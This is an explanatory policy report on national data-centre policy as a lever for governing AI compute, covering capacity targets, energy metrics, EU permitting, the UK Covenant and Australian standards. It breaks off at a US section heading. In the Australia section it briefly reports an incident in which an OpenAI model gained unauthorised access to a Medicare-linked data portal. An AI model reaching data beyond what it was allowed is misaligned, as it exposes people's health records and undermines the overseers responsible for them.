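# Governing AI Compute through National Data-Centre Policy: Capacity Targets, Energy-Efficiency Standards and Sovereign Infrastructure

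## What a data centre is and why governments use it to steer AI

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of computers, along with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. National data-centre policy is the set of targets, permits, subsidies and technical rules a government uses to influence how many data centres the country has, how much electricity they use and who controls them. It has become part of AI policy because data centres hold the processing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI models.

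The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, at least 37 US states give data centres tax incentives, and Singapore has invited applications for 200 megawatts (MW) of new capacity after a pause that began in 2019, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026). Most such measures have economic or energy aims. The idea that a state could also use compute to steer AI goes back at least to 2018, when Tim Hwang was among the first to outline some of its implications, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, their paper, develops the idea in detail and sorts the possible uses of compute into three categories. How far the idea applies to data-centre policy depends on what happens inside data centres and who does it.

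### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in its accelerators, chips specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. The rest are custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units. Manufacturers typically put two, four or eight GPUs in a server, and operators stack the servers in racks; one rack of Nvidia's NVL72 system holds 72 GPUs in 18 servers. Even in the United States, only 4.2 million of 30.9 million servers had accelerators in 2024, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. They expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of the total by 2030.

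The network inside the building matters almost as much as the chips. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow link can delay them all. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) treats networks as one of the layers on which a country's control of AI depends. Cruzes is an engineer at Ciena, which sells network equipment, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

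Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Fans and chilled air can cool racks of up to roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts (kW), according to Cruzes. Above that, operators pipe liquid to the chips or immerse the servers in it. An AI rack is about the size of a large refrigerator, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that by 2027 one could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households.

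A data centre also needs a grid connection, which is often the slowest part to get. The IEA reports that waiting times run to five or ten years in many jurisdictions and that a transformer takes two to three years to arrive. Some US companies plan to generate their own electricity from gas on site, but only about a fifth of those projects had begun clearing land or building when the agency checked satellite images. Whoever decides on grid connections therefore has a say over most projects long before accelerators are installed.

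### IT power and facility power

People usually give the size of a data centre in watts, but the figure depends on what they measure. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A third measure of size, grid connection capacity, is the maximum power the operator has asked for, including a margin for spare equipment and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of that capacity on average, but warn that the evidence is thin.

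If a site's IT equipment draws 100 MW on average and its PUE is 1.3, the whole facility draws 130 MW. If that is 50% of its grid connection, the operator would have asked the grid company for 260 MW. A journalist could correctly call this a 100, 130 or 260 MW data centre. None of these figures gives the amount of computation, which also depends on the chips and how heavily they are used.

### How much electricity data centres use

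No single body measures data-centre electricity use everywhere, so the shares below come from different kinds of estimate. The IEA and Smith and colleagues model use in the world and the United States from server shipments. The EU's current share comes from The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026), and its forecast from The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The figure for China is an estimate from the consultancy Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*.

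| | Recent share of electricity use | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World | slightly over 1.5% (2025) | about 3% |
| United States | 4.7% (2024) | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| European Union | 2.5% (mid-2026 report) | possibly over 3% |
| China | 1.2% (2025) | 2.3% |

The Chinese figure is the least certain. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites estimates from about 100 to 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025, which is 1% to 1.9% of the official national total of 10,400 TWh given in Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Estimates of the world figure also differ. Storrow's *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026) reports that the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts it at nearly 2%.

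Data centres' electricity use is also growing faster in some places than national averages show. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Worldwide, they accounted for 70 TWh of an increase of about 800 TWh.

Only part of this electricity goes to AI. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. In its central projection, AI-focused sites use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 use, which implies that they used less than a third of that year's total. A regulator can therefore learn little about a country's AI from its total data-centre electricity use.

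### Training a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces a model. Software processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, step by step. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training keeps the chips busy throughout a run, while inference varies with user demand. Smith and colleagues assume in their model for 2030 that AI servers work at 80% of their maximum in training and 20% in inference.

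Training and inference also differ in where they can run. A training run needs its accelerators close together and is hard to move once the operator has chosen a site. Inference is easier to spread out because a company can run copies of a model in many places, preferably near users. A country can therefore have many data centres serving its own population without ever hosting the training of a major model.

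Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators cannot rely on monitoring inference alone. A single copy of a model runs on little compute, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially after the weights are stolen or publicly released. Small-scale use may also do great harm. Somebody who designs a pathogen with a model's help, for example, needs to succeed only once. Training, by contrast, requires a large and conspicuous cluster. However, the IEA finds that reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Heavy use of the most capable systems therefore probably now needs large data centres too, which makes it easier to notice, although small-scale misuse remains as hard to detect as before.

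### Who owns, runs and uses a data centre

A single data centre can involve five parties that each answer to different laws. A property fund might own the land and the building shell, while an operator runs the site and maintains the power and cooling. A cloud provider fills the halls with servers and rents out time on them. An AI developer in another country rents several thousand accelerators to train a model, and a hospital in a third country uses the model through an app. In other cases, one company has several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and develops models.

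The split between builder, operator and customer matters because most AI development uses chips that developers rent remotely, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A planning permit binds whoever builds the data centre, while an energy rule usually binds the operator, who may not know which model a customer is training.

Even identifying the operator can be difficult. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud services. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate because they had to use investment as a stand-in for compute and their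 data end in 2024.

### Why compute is open to governance

Compute is physical equipment, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, name four properties that make compute easier to govern.

AI compute is detectable because a large cluster needs thousands of chips, a big building and a great deal of power. However, most large data centres contain general-purpose machines, so a satellite image cannot show whether a site does AI work. Compute is also excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent a chip, whereas nobody can recall a model that is already on the internet.

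Compute can also be measured. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. If 10,000 accelerators can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with access to the records could check this calculation. However, the total measures only the computation used, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount, so any fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time.

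Lastly, the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The Nvidia figure excludes custom chips, which made up 27% of the accelerators in Smith and colleagues' shipment data for 2024, so design is less of a monopoly than that figure suggests. Supply is still hard to expand. A shortage of the fast memory that accelerators need could last until at least late 2027, according to the IEA. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating.

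Sastry and colleagues derive three uses of compute governance from these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using AI, and how. To provide it, a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets compute and for what, for example by giving public-interest researchers access or by changing the pace at which capacity grows. The third is enforcement, which means responding when somebody breaks a rule, as when a cloud provider cuts off a customer whose system is causing harm.

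Richardson and colleagues have since restated the idea in terms of what data-centre operators could do. Drawing on earlier work by Heim and others, they suggest that operators could keep records, verify AI companies' promises about their use of compute, and enforce regulation. The first two roles fall under visibility and the third under enforcement. Allocation is not on their list, which makes sense if it is seen as a decision for governments and investors rather than operators.

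Governing AI through compute has known weaknesses. Monitoring can expose private or commercially sensitive information, and control over compute can concentrate power. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military models, may need little compute. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagree among themselves about which of their proposals are desirable.

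### The tools of data-centre policy

Governments did not design most data-centre rules with any of this in mind. The rules generally act on the building, its electricity supply or the company that runs it, and only indirectly on the computation. The rating scheme that the European Commission proposed in September 2026, for instance, would publish information about energy and water use at sites with more than 500 kW of IT capacity, as The Brussels Times reported. Somebody could read every label and still not know which sites train AI models. With that limit in mind, the main tools could serve the three uses as follows:

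- Capacity targets, which state how much data-centre power a country should have by a given date, could serve allocation by bringing more compute onto home soil.
- Permits and grid access could serve allocation, when officials choose which projects go ahead, and enforcement, when they attach conditions.
- Efficiency rules could serve visibility, in so far as they oblige operators to report on their sites.
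- Technical standards could also serve visibility, because common methods of measurement make those reports comparable.
- Sovereignty criteria, which test how far a service is free of foreign control, could serve allocation through public contracts, and enforcement by favouring operators that domestic courts can reach.

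## What a capacity target in gigawatts counts

Most governments set their capacity targets in gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts), because grid companies allocate power and the industry compares sites by their power capacity. A target can count IT power or facility power, and it can cover all data centres or only those suited to AI. It can also include projects that nobody has started to build, which often affects the total most.

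### From a connection request to a working server

Before a data centre does any computing, its developer has to get planning permission and a grid connection, put up the building and fill it with servers, and customers have to start using them. Projects drop out or shrink along the way, so a count of capacity made early is much larger than one made late. Several organisations have counted the UK's capacity at different stages, and their figures show how large the difference is.

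NESO, the public corporation that operates Great Britain's electricity system, has recorded 72.8 GW of connection requests from data centres, running to 2039. It expects only 5.2 GW (range 3.7 to 6.3 GW) to connect by 2030, partly because some queued projects are unlikely to be viable.

Planning applications give a lower total than connection requests, but that total changes quickly. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used records from Barbour ABI, a firm that tracks construction projects, and found 8.1 GW in the pipeline in April 2026. By September the same firm's count had passed 14 GW, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026), a Russian trade report. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, counted nearly 20 GW of planned or announced projects, but companies that already run data centres had proposed only 5.3 GW of that. Estate agents and infrastructure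 firms had proposed much of the rest, often hoping to find a buyer or tenant.

Even existing capacity is uncertain. Computer Weekly estimated 1.59 GW by identifying likely sites from their energy certificates and inferring their power from their floor area. Alexander lists 154 sites with 2.1 GW of IT power, while Oxford Economics' *The UK's data centre boom* puts IT power at 2.9 GW. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), gives about 2 GW and defines capacity as the maximum power a data centre can draw. If that means facility power, then at a PUE of 1.3 it corresponds to about 1.5 GW of IT power, so two sources that both report "2 GW" may be referring to different amounts of IT power.

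| Stage | UK capacity |
|---|---|
| Grid connection requests, to 2039 (Great Britain) | 72.8 GW |
| Planned or announced, autumn 2026 | over 14 to nearly 20 GW |
| Expected to be grid-connected by 2030 (Great Britain) | 5.2 GW |
| Existing sites plus approved projects due by 2030 | 4.9 GW |
| Installed | 1.6 to 2.9 GW |
| Average power used, 2023 | about 0.6 GW |

The last row comes from a NESO estimate, cited by Oxford Economics, that data centres used 5.0 terawatt-hours in 2023. That is an average of 0.57 GW over the year's 8,760 hours, or little more than a third of the lowest estimate of installed capacity. Some of this gap is normal, because operators keep spare equipment and, according to NESO's industry contacts, a site's demand takes an average of seven years to build up after it connects. NESO's forecast for 2030 also includes a gap, with sites using 20 terawatt-hours from 5.2 GW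 of connected capacity, or about 44% of their maximum on average.

There is no agreed test for which of these sites count as AI capacity. Computer Weekly doubts that many existing UK sites would qualify, since 77% are smaller than 10 MW and many are old, while a rack of AI servers can draw 100 kW and needs liquid cooling. Even a modern "AI-capable" building may be full of ordinary servers.

### From gigawatts to chips to operations

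A data centre that draws 1 GW in total and has a PUE of 1.25 can supply 800 MW to its IT equipment (1,000 MW divided by 1.25). The number of chips this can run depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, needs about 1.3 kW including its share of the server's other components, so 800 MW can run roughly 600,000 of them. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, began shipping in late 2024. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip.

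| 1 GW site, PUE 1.25 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 800 MW | 800 MW |
| Power per chip, with its server | 1.3 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Number of chips | about 615,000 | about 444,000 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak for the whole site | 6 × 10²⁰ | 11 × 10²⁰ |

The Blackwell site has 28% fewer chips but can do about 80% more computation with the same electricity. The two chip generations are about two years apart, so computation per watt improved by around a third each year. The *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives a similar rate of 31% a year for machine-learning chips, although that is per chip rather than per watt. If computation per watt kept improving by a third each year, 1 GW of servers bought in 2030 would perform about four times as many operations per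 second as 1 GW bought in 2025. A government could therefore miss its gigawatt target and still have more compute than it planned.

The gain reaches only sites with new chips. A data centre that opened in 2023 stays at its old level until the owner replaces the servers, so two countries with equal capacity in gigawatts can have very different amounts of compute.

Officials do not always do this conversion carefully. DSIT equates 1 GW with about a million high-end chips, but only by assuming that each needs 1 kW and that nothing else in the data centre uses power. At 1.8 kW per chip, 1 GW of IT power runs about 560,000 chips. The annex also equates 420 exaFLOP/s of public computing in 2030 with about 0.2 GW (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The UK's two main public AI supercomputers already provide 21 exaFLOP/s from less than 0.01 GW, so the forecast seems to leave out future efficiency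 gains, which would reduce the power needed.

### Where the UK's 6 GW came from

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, forecast that the country would need "at least 6GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030". DSIT called this three times the capacity available at the time, but its figure for existing capacity included data centres of every kind.

The roadmap does not show how DSIT arrived at 6 GW, but the figure most likely comes from modelling by the consultancy McKinsey in the annex. In McKinsey's middle scenario, UK demand for compute grows from 1.8 GW of IT power in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030, but this covers all computing, including ordinary databases and websites. McKinsey expects this traditional computing to grow by 6% a year to 2.4 GW in 2035, which puts it at about 1.8 GW in 2030 and leaves roughly 4.5 GW for AI. If the 6 GW did come from this model, somebody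 relabelled a forecast for all data centres as a forecast for AI. However, the model leaves out any large growth in training the most advanced AI models in the UK, which would add to demand. DSIT describes the analysis as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast.

The number has since taken on other meanings. The annex also gives 6 GW as the capacity that AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps developers to build large sites, would be able to deliver. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published that October, states that protecting the national interest "will require" 6 GW. Clark and colleagues, summarising government estimates a month later, refer to 6 GW of data-centre capacity without limiting it to AI. The published modelling forecasts what customers might want to buy, and nothing in it shows that the country must have that amount.

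The shortfall DSIT reports also depends on which scenarios it compares. Its headline gap of 5 GW comes from comparing the highest demand, 8.5 GW, with a supply of 3.3 GW. With middle demand, the gap is 3 GW. The annex's chart of the medium supply scenario adds up to 5.3 GW in 2030, which would leave a gap of only 1 GW with middle demand.

The UK will probably miss its target of 6 GW of AI capacity in 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) called the target unlikely to be met at the pace of construction in mid-2025. Computer Weekly's total of 4.9 GW assumes that every approved project due by 2030 is finished on time. Adding projects that still lack permission would bring the total to just about 6 GW, but they would have to start construction in 2027. These totals, like NESO's, include ordinary data centres. Even at the top of NESO's range, 6.3 GW, the AI share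 would be well below 6 GW unless nearly all the existing sites were converted to AI use.

Large sites also fill up slowly. DSIT wants a core group of sites that can each serve at least 500 MW by 2030, with one growing beyond 1 GW. Alexander found only one operating UK site above 100 MW. The biggest project in Computer Weekly's data, at Elsham in Lincolnshire, is due to reach its full 1 GW in 2037.

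### The EU's plan to triple capacity

The *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a regulation the European Commission proposed in June 2026, aims to triple EU data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to "reach the needed capacity by 2035". Tripling requires growth of about 25% a year over five years, or 17% a year over seven. How much must be built depends on the starting capacity, which is disputed.

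Estimates put the EU's present capacity at about 12 GW, but the data centres that have reported to the EU's energy-efficiency database total only about 6.4 GW. The figures differ mainly because sites with less than 500 kW of IT power do not have to report and many larger ones have not done so, whereas estimates of the whole market are meant to include both. Different definitions may also explain part of the gap. If the 12 GW were facility power, dividing by a PUE of 1.3 would give 9.2 GW of IT power, which would close about half the gap.

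Tripling 12 GW gives 36 GW, and tripling 6.4 GW gives about 19 GW. The gap of about 17 GW is larger than the EU's entire present capacity on either count. If the Commission used reported capacity as its baseline, better compliance with the reporting rules would look like growth even if nobody built anything.

Under Article 15 of the proposal, the European Commission would monitor how much available compute capacity is increasing, how much data-centre capacity users want, and how large the gap between supply and demand is. Measuring compute in operations rather than watts would let the Commission see the effect of newer chips. The estimate of demand would matter most because the capacity "needed" by 2035 depends on it, and the UK's experience suggests that such estimates can vary widely. The Commission's summary of the article does not mention recording who uses the compute or which models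 they train.

### Targets in China and Singapore

China has set a national target in operations per second instead of watts. In October 2023 six government bodies called for more than 300 exaFLOP/s of computing power by 2025, and officials reported 280 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024. This kind of target takes better chips into account, but a total in exaFLOP/s means little unless the government also fixes the number format, because the same chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

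The Chinese total also included a lot of idle equipment. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had built AI data centres quickly, often without customers or the expertise to run them.

Singapore controls capacity much more directly, because companies there compete for the right to build. The government awarded about 80 MW to four applicants in 2023, and in 2024 it set out a plan for at least 300 MW more. Its current call for 200 MW is a step towards that. A target in Singapore is therefore close to a quota of permissions to build. The government can be fairly sure of allocating 300 MW, though the companies still have to build it and find users.

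The UK's target for publicly funded compute is smaller than its 6 GW target and easier to check. DSIT plans to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and other approved users, from 21 to 420 exaFLOP/s by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The government pays for this capacity and decides who uses it, so it can be held responsible if it does not deliver it.

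### Does a country need data centres at home to have a say in AI?

Governments usually justify capacity targets by more than economic growth. HM Treasury argues that the UK needs its own data centres so that British people and firms "have a say in how AI develops". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming part of the health service, defence and other critical services.
2. A country that relies almost entirely on data centres abroad could lose access when compute is scarce.
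3. Data centres at home give more secure access to AI models and keep the country in the international conversation about AI.
4. For the UK, this requires 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030.

AI is entering critical services, but those services need far less than 6 GW. DSIT expects the whole public sector to need up to 0.2 GW in 2030, and its annex concludes that existing data centres already meet "sovereign demand", meaning work that has to stay in the country. Private companies also provide critical services, and some uses, such as self-driving cars, need responses too quickly to rely on data centres on another continent. However, DSIT expects much of the growth to come from consumer applications. A shortage of capacity for chatbots in online shops, for example, would be inconvenient but would not threaten national security.

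The risk of losing access is a better argument for building compute at home, although renting it abroad has advantages. Training can tolerate delays of more than 100 milliseconds, so a British developer can use a data centre in Virginia or Norway. DSIT estimates that training a model like GPT-4 would cost about £1 billion more in the UK than in the United States, and that UK power costs were around four times as high in 2023. But a rental contract may fail when the country needs it, because a foreign government intervenes or a supplier serves its domestic customers first. The European Commission makes a similar point about the three non-EU companies that control over 70% of Europe's cloud market.

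This reply works only if domestic compute would stay available. Alexander finds that large American firms dominate the UK's construction pipeline, and locating a data centre in Britain does not remove a foreign owner's control. A domestic location probably helps, since a government can send inspectors to a building in its own territory but not to one in Virginia. But a target in gigawatts counts a data centre the same whether or not the government could rely on it in a crisis.

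Demand is the weakest part of the case for any particular target. McKinsey's scenarios for the UK in 2030 run from 5.1 to 8.5 GW. DSIT acknowledges that more efficient models could reduce the need for compute, or increase it by making AI more popular, and that demand could fall short if businesses find AI less useful than they expected. The usual reply is that grid connections take years, so a country that waits for certainty about demand will be too late. This is a good reason to prepare land and power early, but a much weaker reason to install chips early, because servers bought later do more work per watt.

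Idle capacity also counts towards a target, but it gives nobody more influence over AI. Some spare capacity is useful in an emergency, but only if it includes working servers that the government could direct to urgent tasks. An empty hall with a grid connection would be of little use in a sudden shortage, because accelerators would be the hardest thing to buy.

It is also doubtful that 6 GW would give the UK much influence. DSIT's figures imply that 3.3 GW would be 1.5% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2030, so 6 GW would be about 2.7%. The UK had 3% in 2024, so meeting the target would roughly preserve its share. Influence may not depend on share alone, since a company with billions of pounds invested in British sites has a reason to listen to British regulators, but the company can also threaten to build its next site elsewhere.

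The UK also has influence through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The roadmap guarantees the institute dedicated access to public compute. The institute would use only part of the expanded AI Research Resource, all of which needs about 0.2 GW by DSIT's conversion.

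## How governments speed up building, and the conditions they attach

A developer may wait years for a permit and a grid connection, so a government can speed up construction by letting some projects go first. Under conditional support, the state offers something scarce, such as land, a fast permit, a grid connection, money or time on a public supercomputer, and in return may attach conditions that other companies do not have to meet.

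A general rule, unlike a condition on government support, binds every data centre of a given kind. A company that breaks a rule can be fined or lose its right to operate, whereas a company that declines conditional support loses only the support. The same requirement can take either form. HM Treasury wants new data centres in the UK to have a PUE of 1.3 or better, but only developers that want the government's help with a grid connection must meet this figure. If Parliament wrote 1.3 into law as a minimum performance standard, all developers of new data centres would have to meet it.

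The difference matters for AI safety because a government can often attach a condition without new legislation, but the condition applies only to companies that want what the government is offering.

### Fast permits in the EU

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which contains the plan to triple EU capacity, would require member states to set up areas where data centres get permits quickly. The European Commission sent the proposal to the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, on 3 June 2026. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text before it becomes law, and they can still change any article described here.

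A company that wanted to build a 200 MW data centre under these rules would go through roughly four steps:

1. The member state designates an acceleration zone. Under Article 10, every country where companies are adding data-centre capacity has six months from the Act's entry into force to designate at least one. Officials have to consider the available grid power, network connections, possible uses for waste heat and whether the land has been built on before.
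2. The member state issues an "aggregated baseline permit" for the whole zone. Article 13 requires officials to carry out the zone's environmental assessments and planning procedures before they issue it, so that each company does not have to start from nothing.
3. The company applies only for what the baseline permit leaves out, such as permits specific to its own installation. Article 12 entitles it to help from a single information point, which can also coordinate its application for a grid connection.
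4. The authorities decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application.

The 12-month limit covers permits but not grid connections, and Article 13 does not provide for automatic approval if officials miss the deadline. If the grid company needs five years to connect a site, getting the permit a year earlier will not let the data centre open any sooner. Where a country puts its zones therefore probably matters more than how fast it issues permits, since a zone beside a substation with spare capacity could save years.

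In return, developers would face few conditions at EU level. Article 11 leaves member states to set sustainability requirements for their zones. They would have to use common EU indicators, which would make the requirements easier to compare, but each country would choose its own levels, so a government that wanted to attract developers could set lenient ones. Member states would also have to stop companies from speculatively reserving land or power and keeping competitors out.

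### Strategic projects and compute for frontier AI

Article 14 creates a separate status for individual data centres. The Commission could designate a project as strategic if it met at least two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services such as healthcare, research or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable, for example by adding large clean generation and storage on the same site.
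- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of compute in its area and contributes significantly to the local economy.

Six of the ten ways to choose two of the five criteria leave out the one on sustainable or innovative features. For example, a data centre that served hospitals in a region short of compute could qualify with ordinary cooling and no clean power of its own. None of the criteria concerns the models that customers train.

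The designation would last for the project's predicted lifetime, but the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria. This power is useful because a one-off permit gives officials little leverage over a site that has already opened. However, the strength of the threat depends on what the company would lose, and Article 14 refers to "rights connected to that status" without listing any.

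Under Articles 8 and 9, the Commission could recognise a pioneering effort to develop the most advanced AI as a "frontier AI priority project" if at least three member states took part and pooled computing time for it. The EU and its member states would then have to provide enough compute for the project, and the EU would have to match the member states' contribution, both subject to available capacity.

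If three countries contributed 2, 3 and 5 million accelerator-hours, the EU would add at least 10 million, for a total of at least 20 million. Twenty million hours on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, come to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A general-purpose model trained with that much compute would exceed the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act, a separate law already in force, presumes systemic risk. A developer that put the model on the EU market would have to evaluate it and report serious incidents.

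Articles 8 and 9 add no safety condition. The AI Act makes one largely unnecessary for a model of this size, but a public body that supplies the compute is in a strong position to ask for more than the legal minimum, such as early access for government testers.

### The UK's Growth Zones and Covenant

The most valuable thing the UK government can offer developers is electricity. It has designated five AI Growth Zones, which are areas suited to data centres of more than 500 MW, and DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out the support for them. Developers there will get priority for grid capacity that other projects give up, and a new mechanism will reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. DSIT is also paying for planning experts and considering whether to cut the time for deciding the largest applications from 18 months to 12. It estimates that the whole package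 could bring power to a site up to five years earlier.

From April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time, data centres in some zones will also pay less for electricity. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT puts the saving for a 500 MW site at up to £80 million a year. A site of that size in Scotland would use 4.38 million MWh and save £105 million if it ran at full power all year, so DSIT's figure implies average use of about 76% of capacity. At 44%, the average implied by NESO's forecast for 2030, the saving would be about £46 million.

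The main condition for the discount is location. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry, and a data centre nearby can use the surplus. The zones should also benefit local people, but mostly through public money. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, a property tax on companies, for 25 years, and DSIT will spend up to £5 million per zone on skills and AI adoption. The package contains no AI-safety condition.

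HM Treasury's Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, is more openly an exchange. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, quotes the government as offering faster delivery "in return for responsible development". The Covenant has five tests, the last two of which Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post, summarises:

1. On electricity bills, data centres should cover any energy costs they create, make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request and support investment in clean power.
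2. On local communities, strategic data centres should agree a Local Benefit Plan, with substantial investment linked to the size of the site. This comes on top of the contributions that planning law already requires.
3. On the environment, new sites should have a PUE of 1.3 or better, take little from the public water supply and pass on waste heat where somebody nearby can use it. Strategic sites should report every year on energy, water and emissions.
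4. On jobs and supply chains, data centres should create local jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour UK suppliers. The most strategically important sites should also contribute to the development of British AI hardware.
5. On security, data centres should provide reliable compute for the health service and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and share relevant information with the government. They should also take part in exercises on which essential services to prioritise.

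As Clark and colleagues explain, the Covenant's five tests are voluntary, but "strategic" data centres that meet them get government support. A strategic site can receive reserved grid capacity or take over another project's contract for a connection before 2030. "Exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own power, for instance with gas turbines, until their connection is ready. Ordinary data centres lose nothing by ignoring the tests, and the government only encourages existing operators to publish annual reports.

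HM Treasury has not yet defined "strategic", so developers cannot tell which group they belong to. According to Bot Mutiny, the Covenant also gives no amounts for the Local Benefit Plans and no penalty for missing a test.

Kat Jones of the campaign group Action to Protect Rural Scotland calls the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). She is right that nobody faces a fine, but a condition can work without one if the support is valuable enough. A place near the front of the grid queue is worth a lot, because developers have requested 14 times as much capacity as NESO expects to connect by 2030. The greater weakness is that the government needs the developers too. It wants 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and will probably miss that target, so ministers will find it hard to reject a large project for failing one test.

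Data centres may also create fewer jobs than the jobs test leads people to expect. Clark and colleagues note that a £10 billion campus in Blyth, in north-east England, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested.

### From expectations to law in Australia

Australia began with conditional support and is now moving to general rules. In March 2026 the federal government published expectations for data centres and planned to prioritise those that used renewable energy and did not push up power prices, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports that in July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards to replace the non-binding expectations. Large data centres would have to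 be "net-generators", putting as much power into the grid as they use, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

The government opened a consultation on the details in September. Its paper, *Getting it right* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026), separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. The data-centre requirements would apply to facilities of 30 MW or more, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Operators would have to pay for enough new renewable generation to offset their demand, with batteries, hydropower or gas to cover periods of low output. They would also have to pay for their grid connections, help fund water infrastructure and cut their electricity use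 when the grid is under stress.

The energy requirement is demanding. A data centre that draws an average of 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. If a wind farm produces 35% of its maximum output on average, the operator would have to pay for about 286 MW of wind turbines.

Albanese had made an exception before the consultation opened. Queensland and the Northern Territory wanted to let data centres run on fossil fuels, and in August he accepted that the federal rules would not force them to mandate renewable energy. He had said he did not want "eight different systems operating around the country", but a developer that dislikes the energy rule may now be able to avoid it by building in Brisbane instead of Sydney.

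Beyond the energy and water conditions, companies that train large models in Australia would have to meet safety and security standards and report certain AI incidents to the federal government. In November Albanese extended this approach to all frontier AI companies operating in the country, whether or not they train models there. He was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health system.

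Under the November plan, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development to deployment and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies would have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks.

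These duties are part of the same planned legislation as the data-centre standards, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. In July the government intended to legislate in early 2027. By November it had not set a date for introducing the safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

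### Federal land in the United States

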